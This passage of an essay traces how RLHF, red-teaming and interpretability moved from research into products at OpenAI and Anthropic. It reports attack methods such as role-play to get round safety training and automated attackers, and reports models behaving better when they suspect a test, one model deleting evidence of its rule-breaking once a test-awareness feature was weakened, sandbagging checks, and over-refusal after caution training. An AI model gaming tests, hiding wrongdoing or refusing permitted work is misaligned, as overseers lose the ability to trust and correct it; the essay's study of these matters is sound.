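"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, openly describes whose preferences the model learned. The labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. For most comparisons, the team paid for only one labeller's judgement.

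For a company, the most persuasive result was how little computation the method needed. The extra training for the 175-billion-parameter model used less than 2 percent of the computation that GPT-3 had needed, and the method improved labellers' ratings more than making the model a hundred times larger did. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to adopt it, whoever was running its safety work.

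### What customers were using

On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. The announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), called this the first time the company had applied its alignment research to a product. Two footnotes in the announcement complicate the date.

Customers had been using an earlier version of InstructGPT since January 2021, within about a month of the departure. That version had learned only from demonstrations, without a preference model. But OpenAI must have done much of the preparation in 2020, while Christiano and Askell still worked there. The project therefore took longer than the thirteen months between the departure and January 2022.

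OpenAI acknowledges in the other footnote that the models on sale used "a similar but slightly different training method" from the one in the paper. For most of 2022, people outside the company assumed the difference was minor. Then *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on LessWrong, reported that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF for these models at all. A commenter on the post summarised OpenAI's newly published description of the method, which the company called FeedME. Labellers scored answers from one to seven, and OpenAI trained the next model to imitate the answers that got a seven, along with the labellers' own demonstrations.

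FeedME uses human feedback, since the model learns to imitate answers that people rated highly. But it isn't trained against a preference model, which is the hardest part of RLHF to keep stable. Leike said in the same discussion that the top-rated answers came from a mix of earlier models. Some of those models may have been trained with reinforcement learning, in which case customers were getting its benefits indirectly.

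OpenAI's first commercial model known to have used full RLHF was text-davinci-003, announced on 28 November 2022. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* quotes Scale AI, which had supplied some of the labellers, calling it "a true reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF) model", unlike its predecessor.

### ChatGPT

ChatGPT came out two days later. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) called it "a sibling model to InstructGPT" and said it had used the same methods, with slightly different data. For the first stage, human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had rewritten as dialogue. For the second stage, trainers talked to the chatbot and ranked several alternatives to one of its replies. The company repeated the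 process several times, starting from a model that had finished its basic training in early 2022.

Some of ChatGPT's faults came from the feedback. It was wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. It also gave plausible but wrong answers, and OpenAI explained that reinforcement learning had no source of truth to correct them. Training it to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered.

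The credits list Leike, most of the main InstructGPT authors, including Ouyang and Lowe, and Chelsea Voss from the summarising project. They include none of the thirteen people known to have left for Anthropic in the group move. The first name is John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led the invention of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that both companies used. He stayed at OpenAI while Anthropic's researchers were still learning to keep such training stable, and moved to Anthropic in 2024 for about six months.

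InstructGPT was only one of ChatGPT's sources. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, calls Schulman's WebGPT the direct predecessor of ChatGPT and quotes a team member's description of ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web". The essay also disputes Christiano's view that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. It cites the 1.3-billion-parameter result as evidence, but wrongly treats the larger model in that comparison, which was plain GPT-3, as one that had learned from demonstrations. The 73 percent win rate over the first-stage model is better evidence that reinforcement learning helped, but it doesn't refute Christiano, because OpenAI could have collected more and better demonstrations.

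### Comparing the dates

| Date | Company | Step | Months since the departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | OpenAI | Customers try a model trained on demonstrations | About 1 |
| 27 January 2022 | OpenAI | Models trained on demonstrations and top-rated answers become the default | 13 |
| March 2022 | OpenAI | Paper on InstructGPT, with full RLHF | 14 |
| April 2022 | Anthropic | Paper on its assistant, with full RLHF | 15 |
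| 28 November 2022 | OpenAI | Sale of a model trained with full RLHF | 23 |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI | ChatGPT | 23 |
| 14 March 2023 | Anthropic | Public release of Claude | 26 |

These figures start from OpenAI's announcement of 29 December 2020. OpenAI had human feedback in its standard product thirteen and a half months before Anthropic released Claude if any training on human judgments counts, or three and a half months before if only RLHF counts. The RLHF figure is the fairer comparison because both companies published that method in the spring of 2022.

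Even the smaller gap is weak evidence of who was better at the method, because Anthropic had a working assistant in April 2022 and chose not to release it that year. If it had released the assistant, it might have had an RLHF assistant on the market before OpenAI did.

OpenAI also started with GPT-3, which was finished before the departure and accounted for most of the computation needed for InstructGPT, whereas Anthropic had to find computers and train a large model of its own. The difference in staff is harder to judge. OpenAI had about 30 alignment researchers in 2022, close to the 31 people credited on Anthropic's April paper, but it also had a much larger organisation to run and sell the models.

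OpenAI's biggest advantage may have been its customers. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, and labellers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models nearly four times out of five. The public collections consisted largely of classification and question answering, which made up only about 18 percent of customers' requests. About 57 percent of requests were for open-ended writing and brainstorming. OpenAI could learn this from its own service, while Anthropic had to pay people to make up requests.

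By either definition, OpenAI was the first to sell models trained on human feedback, so the move to Anthropic wasn't necessary for the method to reach customers. The author lists already suggested that OpenAI kept using human feedback after the founders left, and these products are good evidence that it did.

OpenAI's later use of the technique is weaker evidence that a company could have managed without the founders' work, because OpenAI lost Tom Brown and Dario Amodei but kept the model and training method they had helped to build. DeepMind is closer to a test, since it had to build its own large language model. According to *What just happened?*, Geoffrey Irving, an author of earlier OpenAI work on human feedback, helped to start that model and then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. One experienced person and the published papers were apparently enough for DeepMind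 to build a research system, though it also had plenty of money and engineers.

OpenAI also still had help from people who had left. Ouyang and colleagues judged InstructGPT by whether it was helpful, honest and harmless, a standard they took from Askell's first paper at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan and Ben Mann, both at Anthropic by then, commented on their draft.

Competition could have affected both companies' release dates. OpenAI might have launched ChatGPT later if no rivals had been working on chatbots, and once ChatGPT was out, Anthropic had less reason to hold Claude back. It is unclear what OpenAI would have done if the group had stayed. It would have had more engineers for the work, but if Amodei had also won the veto he reportedly asked for, the safety team could have delayed InstructGPT or ChatGPT.

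## Red-teaming: from misuse analysis to large-scale testing with crowdworkers

Anthropic trained its 2022 assistant partly on conversations in which paid workers tried to make a model misbehave. OpenAI had published nothing like this when Anthropic's founders left. Its staff had studied the models' biases and how people might misuse them. Its policy researchers had also recommended red-teaming to the whole industry.

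### Misuse and bias studies at OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, which gave its staff time to look for misuse before each larger version came out. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes how they assessed who might want to misuse the model, monitored online forums and tested for bias. It also reports on tests by outside partners. Jack Clark and Amanda Askell worked on the report.

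*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, analyzed misuse with a framework from computer security, in which a threat's risk depends on its likelihood and potential damage. The researchers read forums and chat groups where people discuss disinformation, malware and fraud. After GPT-2 came out, they had seen plenty of talk about misusing it, but fewer experiments and no successful use. State-backed groups don't plan in public, so OpenAI asked professional threat analysts about them. The analysts had noticed no change in the groups' operations. The researchers concluded that low- and mid-skilled groups were not an immediate threat, but that more reliable models could change this.

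They also measured bias with fixed openings. They gave GPT-3 texts such as "The detective was a", for 388 occupations, and compared the probabilities of a male and a female word coming next. Their overall score was

average of log(P(female word) / P(male word))

A score of zero would mean no preference between male and female words. GPT-3 scored −1.11, so if the logarithms are natural, a female word was typically about a third as likely as a male one. Adding "competent" before the occupation lowered the score to −2.14, which on the same assumption makes a female word less than an eighth as likely. Adding "incompetent" instead left the score close to −1.11. In texts about religion, GPT-3 used words connected with terrorism more often near Islam than near other faiths.

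Whether any of this was red-teaming depends on the definition. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's main paper on the subject, uses the word for attacking a model to get harmful output and then updating the model to avoid it. The GPT-2 and GPT-3 studies did neither in any organised way. OpenAI's researchers studied possible attackers and gave the model standard questions, but the only attacks on record are informal ones, such as the founder's fake news articles in an English airport. Later papers make the same distinction. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) separates red-teaming, a practice from American military exercises of the 1960s, from ordinary tests of bias, and *STAR* (2024) reserves the term for adversarial probing. The GPT-3 paper's list of contributions does use the word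 once, for Gretchen Krueger, who "edited and red-teamed the policy sections", but there it means looking for holes in the paper's text.

OpenAI's policy staff knew the concept well. In April 2020 Miles Brundage, Clark, Askell and dozens of co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report on making AI developers' claims verifiable. They defined a red team exercise as a structured search for flaws, often by a dedicated team that adopts "an attacker's mindset and methods", and recommended that every organisation developing AI run such exercises. They also warned that few AI developers had the necessary expertise.

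Experience with customers soon showed the limits of forecasting misuse. OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had stopped hundreds of people and groups who had tried to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but had also encountered spam for dubious medical products and users acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI admitted that it had filtered toxic text from GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have because it had at first seen the model as an internal research project.

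### Paying people to attack a model

Anthropic began collecting attacks in November 2021, ten months after its founding, and continued until June 2022. It hired 324 people in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour, which brought their pay to at least $15 an hour, California's minimum wage. Upwork freelancers earned $20 an hour.

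Before each conversation, the worker wrote a short description of the planned attack. The worker talked to the assistant, usually for up to four turns, without knowing which model was answering. As in the work on the April 2022 assistant, the worker picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn and decided what "harmful" meant. Seeing two replies gave the worker two chances to get a harmful one. Ganguli and colleagues told workers to be creative, to avoid obvious profanity and to choose only subjects they were comfortable with.

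The crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts, which Anthropic released to other researchers. About 50 workers made roughly 80 percent of them. Paying the workers cost at least $60,000, and Ganguli and colleagues estimated that engineering and computation raised the total cost at least tenfold.

The idea of paying people to provoke a chatbot was not new. Facebook researchers had already published about 5,000 such conversations, with models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. Anthropic's largest model had 52 billion, and the company could compare the same safety measures at three sizes:

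| Model type | How it worked | Attempts at 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters | Harmlessness score as size grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Saw one sample conversation, with no safety measure | 1,151; 2,587; 1,414 | No clear trend |
| Prompted | Used the 14 model conversations from Anthropic's 2021 work | 2,044; 2,174; 17,739 | No clear trend |
| Rejection sampling | Wrote 16 replies and showed the 2 that a preference model rated least harmful | 1,445; 1,263; 1,273 | No clear trend, but high at every size |
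| RLHF | Trained to write replies that the preference model scored highly | 2,498; 2,292; 3,081 | Rose, reaching the level of rejection sampling at the largest size |

The largest prompted model received nearly half of all the attempts because Anthropic used its conversations to train the preference models.

### Which models resisted

Ganguli and colleagues measured the success of attacks in two ways. Workers rated their own attacks from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful), and reported success about 35 percent of the time. A preference model also scored each of the assistant's replies for harmlessness, and the researchers used the lowest score in each conversation as the second measure.

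The paper's best-known result is that models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types did not. That holds only for the harmlessness score, as the workers' own ratings had no clear trend with size for any type of model. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the score favours RLHF models, because the company had trained them to raise it. Anthropic's April 2022 experiments had already shown that such scores can become misleading. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, and independent judges would have tested it better.

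The evidence for rejection sampling is stronger, since those models were the hardest to attack on both measures. But this was often because they gave evasive replies. The method also takes a lot of computation to run, because the model writes 16 replies for each one it uses, whereas RLHF moves most of the computation into training.

More surprisingly, models prompted with Anthropic's 14 polite conversations did no better than plain ones against live attackers. In 2021 Anthropic had found that the same prompt made large models less toxic. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the earlier test was too easy because its fixed openings did not adapt to the model's answers. This result is the study's best argument for red-teaming, because a company that relied on the fixed test would have thought it had a working defence.

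The workers did not all attack the same models in the same way, which could have distorted these comparisons. The researchers fitted a statistical model that controlled for each worker's skill, the harmfulness of the plan and the hiring site, and the main results held.

### Disagreement over what counted as success

To find out whether other people shared the attackers' view of their own success, Anthropic had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations, half with the largest prompted model and half with the largest RLHF model. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa:

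κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

- P is the share of pairs of raters who agree.
- Pₑ is the share who would agree by chance.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.32 among the attacker and the three reviewers on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. If half the attacks succeeded, a kappa of 0.49 would mean that two raters agreed about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

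Ganguli and colleagues called this poor to fair agreement. Agreement was low partly because they had never defined harm and partly because expertise was missing. Some attackers asked about weapons or drugs, and nobody knew whether those attackers could tell a dangerous answer from nonsense. A success rate of 35 percent is therefore a rough figure. Researchers still have not settled how to count successful attacks, and *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) takes up the question again.

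The reviewers also labelled the subject of each attack. The most common labels were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying or cheating. Attacks in the last category succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. In another 916 attempts, workers sought private information about people, and the models often made up the details.

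Workers were paid by the set, and some lowered the quality of the data by reusing one template with a few words changed so they could finish faster. The data also had gaps. Nobody asked the models for malicious code, although the models had learned to program. Anthropic's staff found in informal tests that role-play could get round the RLHF model's training, but this weakness does not appear in the published collection.

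### The workers' welfare

Reading and provoking abusive text can harm people, as companies already knew from the experience of content moderators. Liane Lovitt, who led the study with Deep Ganguli, reviewed the research and interviewed trust and safety professionals from large technology companies. On their advice, Anthropic gave workers clear warnings, encouraged breaks and let them avoid any subject they found upsetting.

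The researchers took more care with the reviewers, who had to read conversations they had not written. Only Upwork freelancers did this work. They earned at least $20 an hour with no quota, could preview a conversation and skip it, and shared a Slack channel with the researchers. In a survey, they rated ten feelings from 0 to 4, averaging 0.31 for "upset", 0.24 for "afraid" and 1.73 for "attentive".

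These figures are reassuring, but they come from 49 responses by 15 people who had chosen the work and were in daily contact with their employer. For the much larger group on Mechanical Turk, Anthropic relied on surveys and informal feedback, and reported that the workers enjoyed the task. Those workers were also paid per conversation, although the professionals had recommended hourly pay as a protection.

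### Where the researchers came from

Neither leader of the study had come from OpenAI. Lovitt is not among the thirteen people known to have left OpenAI in the group move, and Ganguli had been at Stanford University. Ganguli already knew Clark, and the two had helped write up a workshop on GPT-3, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). Participants discussed remedies including a larger set of bias tests to run before deployment, but this was still only a proposal.

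"Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms" has 36 authors, twelve of whom had moved from OpenAI. Most of the twelve had trained the models or built the computing systems, but three worked directly on the red-teaming. Askell, Clark and Ben Mann designed and ran the experiments with Ganguli, Lovitt and Jackson Kernion, and Mann and Kernion built the interface. The people who had done most of the corresponding work on GPT-3 did not move to Anthropic. Ariel Herbert-Voss had analysed the threats and Sandhini Agarwal the biases, both with advice from Clark.

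The founders brought only part of red-teaming with them to Anthropic. Clark and Askell brought the idea and an interest in misuse, and Mann brought engineering skill, but OpenAI had no working practice for them to bring. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that they had been unsure how to proceed at many points, even after reading the literature, and that they had worked "in isolation". They built the practice from Facebook's earlier experiment, advice from trust and safety professionals, and Anthropic's own system for collecting human feedback.

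Krueger, who had stayed at OpenAI, gave detailed comments on the Anthropic draft, and Clark had commented on OpenAI's account of misuse a few months earlier.

### Language models and specialists as testers

DeepMind published another approach in February 2022, while Anthropic's crowdworkers were still red-teaming. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) describes using one language model to attack another. The attacking model generated questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a third model, a classifier, picked out the offensive answers.

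DeepMind gave the attacking model a simple instruction to list questions for someone, and it wrote half a million. About 3.7 percent drew an offensive reply, for a total of 18,444 failures found without anyone writing an attack. The researchers then trained the attacking model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. The rate rose above 40 percent, but 78 percent of the questions now contained the same word because the model had learned to repeat one trick. A penalty for moving too far from the original model, like the one in RLHF, kept the questions more varied but made them somewhat less successful.

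Automated testing is cheap and can cover far more cases than human testers, but it finds only what the classifier recognises. Perez and colleagues had trained their classifier on Facebook's conversations, in which people were paid to provoke a chatbot, so their automated method still depended on human work. They presented it as a complement to human testers. Ethan Perez, the first author, had joined Anthropic by the time of its red-teaming paper and helped to frame that paper. His experience of the method came from DeepMind rather than OpenAI. Others have since developed automated attacks much further, as in *GPT-Red* (2026).

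OpenAI chose outside experts by field to test its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, and in August of that year it began recruiting experts to test GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), they tried early versions of the model and versions with safety measures still in development. OpenAI took its definition of red-teaming word for word from the April 2020 report, which shows that the company had kept the idea that Clark and Askell also took with them when they left.

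Experts can judge answers that crowdworkers can't, but there are few of them, and they may disagree. The Financial Times (2023) interviewed several GPT-4 testers. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African among them, found the model's tone discriminatory. Those who had tested it for national security risks disagreed about how safe it was. OpenAI wrote that the exercise was not a comprehensive evaluation. It later set up a standing network of outside testers, some of whom might work as little as five to ten hours a year. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes the company's procedures for working with such experts.

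### From the study to Claude

Anthropic used red-teaming data in training before it made red-teaming a regular test for release. The workers' first comparisons were used to train the assistant of April 2022, within about five months of the start of collection. That December, *Constitutional AI* reused about 42,000 of the workers' prompts to draw out replies that a model then criticised and revised. This method no longer needed people to judge which reply was less harmful, though it still relied on attacks that people had written. Since Claude came out three months later, the attacks very probably helped to train it. If so, red-teaming first contributed to a public product in March 2023, 26 months after the founding and 16 months after the first attacks.

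Testing before Claude's release is harder to date. Anthropic's staff had been attacking its models informally since at least 2022. In March 2023, around the time of Claude's release, Paul Christiano's non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, reported that it had tested early versions of Claude and GPT-4 for the ability to acquire resources and copy themselves.

The 2022 crowdworker study had lacked specialists and suggested bringing in organisations with the relevant expertise. In July 2023 Anthropic reported that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours over six months testing whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. By that account, the work began around the start of 2023, before Claude was on sale and about five months after OpenAI had started recruiting experts.

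By 2026 Anthropic was publishing its test results in long documents called system cards. One recent card covers harmful requests, made singly or over a whole conversation, and harmless ones, used to check whether a model refuses too much. It also covers child safety, self-harm, eating disorders, political bias and elections. A standard set of questions about social bias developed from the GPT-3 tests. Testers also try to use agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software, for cyberattacks or influence campaigns. They plant instructions in material the agents read to see whether the agents follow them. Outside red teams take part, and a bounty programme pays other people to find weaknesses.

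Anthropic uses experts and controlled trials for the most dangerous subjects. Before releasing Mythos Preview in April, it had biologists attack the model and ran trials of how much it helped people plan work with viruses. Some of these results trigger safeguards under the Responsible Scaling Policy. For the June release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, testers inside and outside the company attacked the safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that over 1,000 hours of bounty hunting had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets past the safeguards on nearly any request. Outside red teams then failed to find one too. A universal jailbreak is much harder to achieve than a single bad reply, which counted as success in 2022, so these results don't rule out narrower failures.

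Pre-release testing now also covers what a model does when nobody is trying to misuse it. Anthropic used an automated assessment to look for deception and other misbehaviour in Mythos 5. For Fable 5.1, later in the year, METR's staff separately tested how much the model could speed up AI research, and their findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that this risk was low. However, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a model's own misbehaviour could cause catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low". It had become less certain after models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

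## Interpretability: a research programme that took years to reach product decisions

Human feedback and red-teaming both contributed to a public product within about 26 months of Anthropic's founding. Interpretability took 56 months to reach even pre-release testing. Chris Olah brought a research programme on image recognition to Anthropic, but none of his five main collaborators came with him, and much of what the group had learned did not carry over to language models.

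### Curves, cats and cars

Olah's team at OpenAI spent thousands of hours studying a single network, InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into categories. Each neuron in the network multiplies numbers from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds the results and passes on the total if it is positive.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made three claims that it called speculative. The first was that networks consist of features, which are properties of the input that a neuron or a combination of neurons responds to, such as a curve or a floppy ear. The second was that weights connect these features into circuits, which researchers can read as small algorithms. The third was that different networks learn similar features and circuits, though the paper had only anecdotal evidence for this.

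Their clearest example is a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. A curve detector gets its main input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, through a five-by-five grid of weights. The positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so short arcs in the right place and at the right angle add to the detector's total input, while arcs that face the opposite way subtract from it.

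The team tested this explanation in seven ways. They generated images that made a neuron respond as strongly as possible, and the images showed curves. They rotated photographs until one neuron stopped responding and the next in the family started responding. In the most convincing test, they set all the weights by hand, following their explanation, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the learned ones. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) later described this reconstruction in detail.

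Other neurons were harder to explain. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which have nothing obvious in common. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic, and they found a place where the network formed some. One layer had a neuron that detected cars by responding to windows above wheels, but the next layer spread the information about cars across neurons that mainly detected dogs. The researchers called this superposition and suspected that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. It works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

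Superposition makes circuits hard to trace. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

Olah had started this work in 2018 and built several of its tools, but Nick Cammarata, who had done the detailed study of curves, and Gabriel Goh, who had found the first recurring pattern in the circuits, stayed at OpenAI.

### Starting again with language models

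Anthropic published its first major interpretability paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021), on 22 December 2021. It aimed to do for language models what the earlier team had done for InceptionV1. Twelve of the 25 authors had left OpenAI in the group move. In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Neel Nanda gives particular credit to Olah, Nelson Elhage and Catherine Olsson. Elhage and Olsson were not part of the group move.

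They needed new methods because GPT-3 and Claude are transformers, a different kind of network. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token of the text. Every layer reads from these lists and adds its results to them. Attention heads, which InceptionV1 lacks, copy information from one token's list to another's, and the text determines which tokens they copy from. The individual numbers in the residual stream also have no natural meaning, since a developer could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match and get the same behaviour.

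Elhage and colleagues found that they could split the work of an attention head into two parts. Its output for token i is

output_i = W × (sum over j of A_ij × x_j)

- x_j is the list of numbers for token j.
- A_ij is the share of its attention that the head gives to token j when it is working on token i. The shares add up to 1.
- W is a fixed table of weights that determines which information the head copies, and in what form.

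A therefore describes where information comes from and W describes what the head does with it, and researchers can study the two separately.

The researchers began with tiny models. A transformer with no layers predicts the next word from the current word alone, so it learns pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". With one layer of attention, it can combine the current word with one earlier word, so "mind" becomes more likely after "in" if "keep" appeared earlier. The analysis also explained some of the model's mistakes. An attention head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" more likely.

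Models with two layers learned something more useful, which the researchers named induction heads. These continue a pattern of the form A B … A with B. Suppose a story introduces someone called Ada Okafor, and a few sentences later the word "Ada" appears again:

1. At "Okafor", a head in the first layer copies information from the word before. The list of numbers for "Okafor" now includes the fact that "Ada" came before it.
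2. At the second "Ada", a head in the second layer compares the current word with this stored information and finds the match at "Okafor".
3. The same head copies "Okafor" forward, which makes it more likely as the next word.

The mechanism needs at least two layers, because the second step uses the result of the first. It doesn't depend on what the words mean. When Elhage and colleagues gave the model a random sequence of tokens three times in a row, the heads still found the right places.

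Researchers had found a real algorithm inside a language model within a year of the company's founding. But the models they studied had at most two layers, while GPT-3 has 96. The models also lacked the layers of ordinary neurons that make up much of a normal transformer. Elhage and colleagues had made little progress in understanding those layers and called this "a major weakness of our work".

### Dictionary learning

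Superposition was the main obstacle, and it is probably worse in transformers. Halfway through a model with 50 layers, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and all of them have to pass information through it. A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but for an enormous number that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction, with a little interference between them.

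A researcher who looks at one neuron at a time will miss these directions. For example, three neurons might respond to a cat with the values 5, 3 and 0, and to a car with 5, 0 and 3. The first neuron's value doesn't distinguish cats from cars, but the three values together do. Researchers can use dictionary learning to find such combinations without knowing beforehand what they represent.

Anthropic did this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's internal numbers from a small selection of features. In its simplest form, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

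‖x − x̂‖² + s × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

- x is the list of numbers taken from the language model.
- x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, made by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength.
- f₁, f₂ and so on are the strengths of the features. They are never negative, and each feature's direction has a fixed length.
- s is a constant that the researchers choose.

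The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. The autoencoder has far more features than x has numbers, but the second term pushes it to use only a few for any one token. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

In October 2023 Anthropic's researchers used this method to split 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features, most of which were easier to interpret than the neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, their next major paper on it, describes the worry at the time that the method would never work on a large model.

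*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) answered the question seven months later by applying the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which was already on sale. The team trained three autoencoders on the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and used scaling laws to choose the settings. Tom Henighan, the last-named author, had helped to find the original scaling laws at OpenAI, so the founding group's experience of scaling was of some use here too.

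Many of the features were surprisingly abstract. A single feature could respond to a concept in several languages and in images, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. One feature responded to sycophantic praise and another to sarcastic praise. The researchers could also strengthen a feature artificially and observe how Claude's behavior changed, a technique called steering. When they strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge enough, Claude claimed to be the bridge.

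Templeton and colleagues acknowledged large gaps in their results. The reconstructions left up to 35 percent of the variation in the model's internal numbers unexplained. About 65 percent of the 34 million features never became active, leaving about 12 million that did. Claude could name all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them. They thought that finding a full set of features might take more computation than training Claude had.

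About two weeks later, in June 2024, OpenAI announced an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. Goh was among the researchers. OpenAI had rebuilt enough of its interpretability research since Olah left to get a similar result.

### Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Neither of these experiments affected how a company tested or released a model. The first documented case is from September 2025, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that pre-release tests had included interpretability "for the first time".

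Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 behaved very well in tests designed to tempt it into misconduct, but it often wrote that the situation looked like a test. If it behaved well because it suspected a test, it might do worse with real customers. Discarding the cases where the model mentioned a test wouldn't rule this out, because it might detect one without saying so.

The researchers trained an autoencoder on the model and compared a copy from early in its later training with the finished version. On the misconduct tests, some of the features that had strengthened most had labels such as "fake or suspicious content". They then weakened these and other related features, one at a time, and ran the tests again:

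| Test | Answers that mentioned a test | Misconduct, normal model | Misconduct, feature weakened | Misconduct, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0 | At most 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0 | At most a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | – |

In one scenario, the model was working for a company, had broken the company's rules and could delete the evidence unnoticed. Normally it refused to do so, without mentioning a test. When the researchers weakened an internal direction associated with being tested, it deleted the files.

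Any disturbance to a network might make it behave badly, so they also weakened ten features chosen at random. This caused no misconduct on the 100 invented scenarios. The experiment is therefore good evidence that part of the model's good behaviour depended on signs that it was in a test. Even the altered model did no worse than its predecessor, which is good evidence that most of the good behaviour did not depend on those signs. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* made the same point to readers who might have concluded that the model was secretly dangerous.

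The findings led Anthropic to call for more realistic tests and to recommend making such examinations standard before a release. The findings don't seem to have changed the release itself. In explaining its decision to release the model, Anthropic cited tests of what the model could do in areas such as biology and cyberattacks, and it chose the same level of safeguards as for the previous model.

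### From experiment to routine

Two months later the company repeated the exercise, with less clear results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that weakening the test-related features again made misconduct slightly more common in automated audits. But this time weakening random features also had a smaller effect in the same direction, so some of the increase probably came from disturbing the model at all.

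The researchers also looked for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. They weakened the model's internal features associated with being tested and the directions associated with refusing requests, then gave it questions about laboratory biology. Its scores hardly changed, which suggests it hadn't been sandbagging.

By then Anthropic had stopped using the sabotage and blackmail scenarios as its main evidence about misconduct by agents, because models so often recognised them as tests. Interpretability contributed to this change in how Anthropic assesses models before release, but the models' written remarks might have been reason enough without it.

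In 2026 the company began to use features while a model was still in training. For Claude Mythos Preview, released to a restricted group in April, Anthropic listed concepts including deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating to get a high score, and found matching features. Software regularly sampled the model's work during its later training and flagged any example in which one of these features was unusually strong. A Claude model sorted the flagged examples and removed the innocent ones, such as those where Mythos Preview was only reading about deception, and staff then read the worst of those that remained.

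One flagged example came from a fault in the training setup. The model had to delete some files but had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing became active. The result was technically acceptable, but rewarding it could have taught the model to ignore restrictions, even ones it represented internally as morally binding.

Anthropic sometimes fixed the training problems it found this way, which makes this the clearest case of interpretability changing a model before release. It never used the features directly as a reward or penalty. That was sensible, because a model trained to suppress a "deception" feature might learn to deceive in a way that doesn't activate it.

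No published account shows Anthropic delaying or cancelling a release because of something its researchers saw inside a model. It did restrict access to Mythos Preview, but the reason was the model's skill at finding weaknesses in software, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos*.

Interpretability entered pre-release testing four years and eight months after Anthropic's founding and five and a half years after *Zoom In*. It became production practice at about the end of 2025, once Anthropic had used it on successive models, and Anthropic began using it to monitor training the following spring. Most of the delay arose because nobody knew how to work out what happens inside a large language model. The method that eventually worked was less than two years old when Anthropic first used it to assess a new Claude. Moving between companies added little to the delay, since Olah was at Anthropic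 from the first day.

### How much the methods explain

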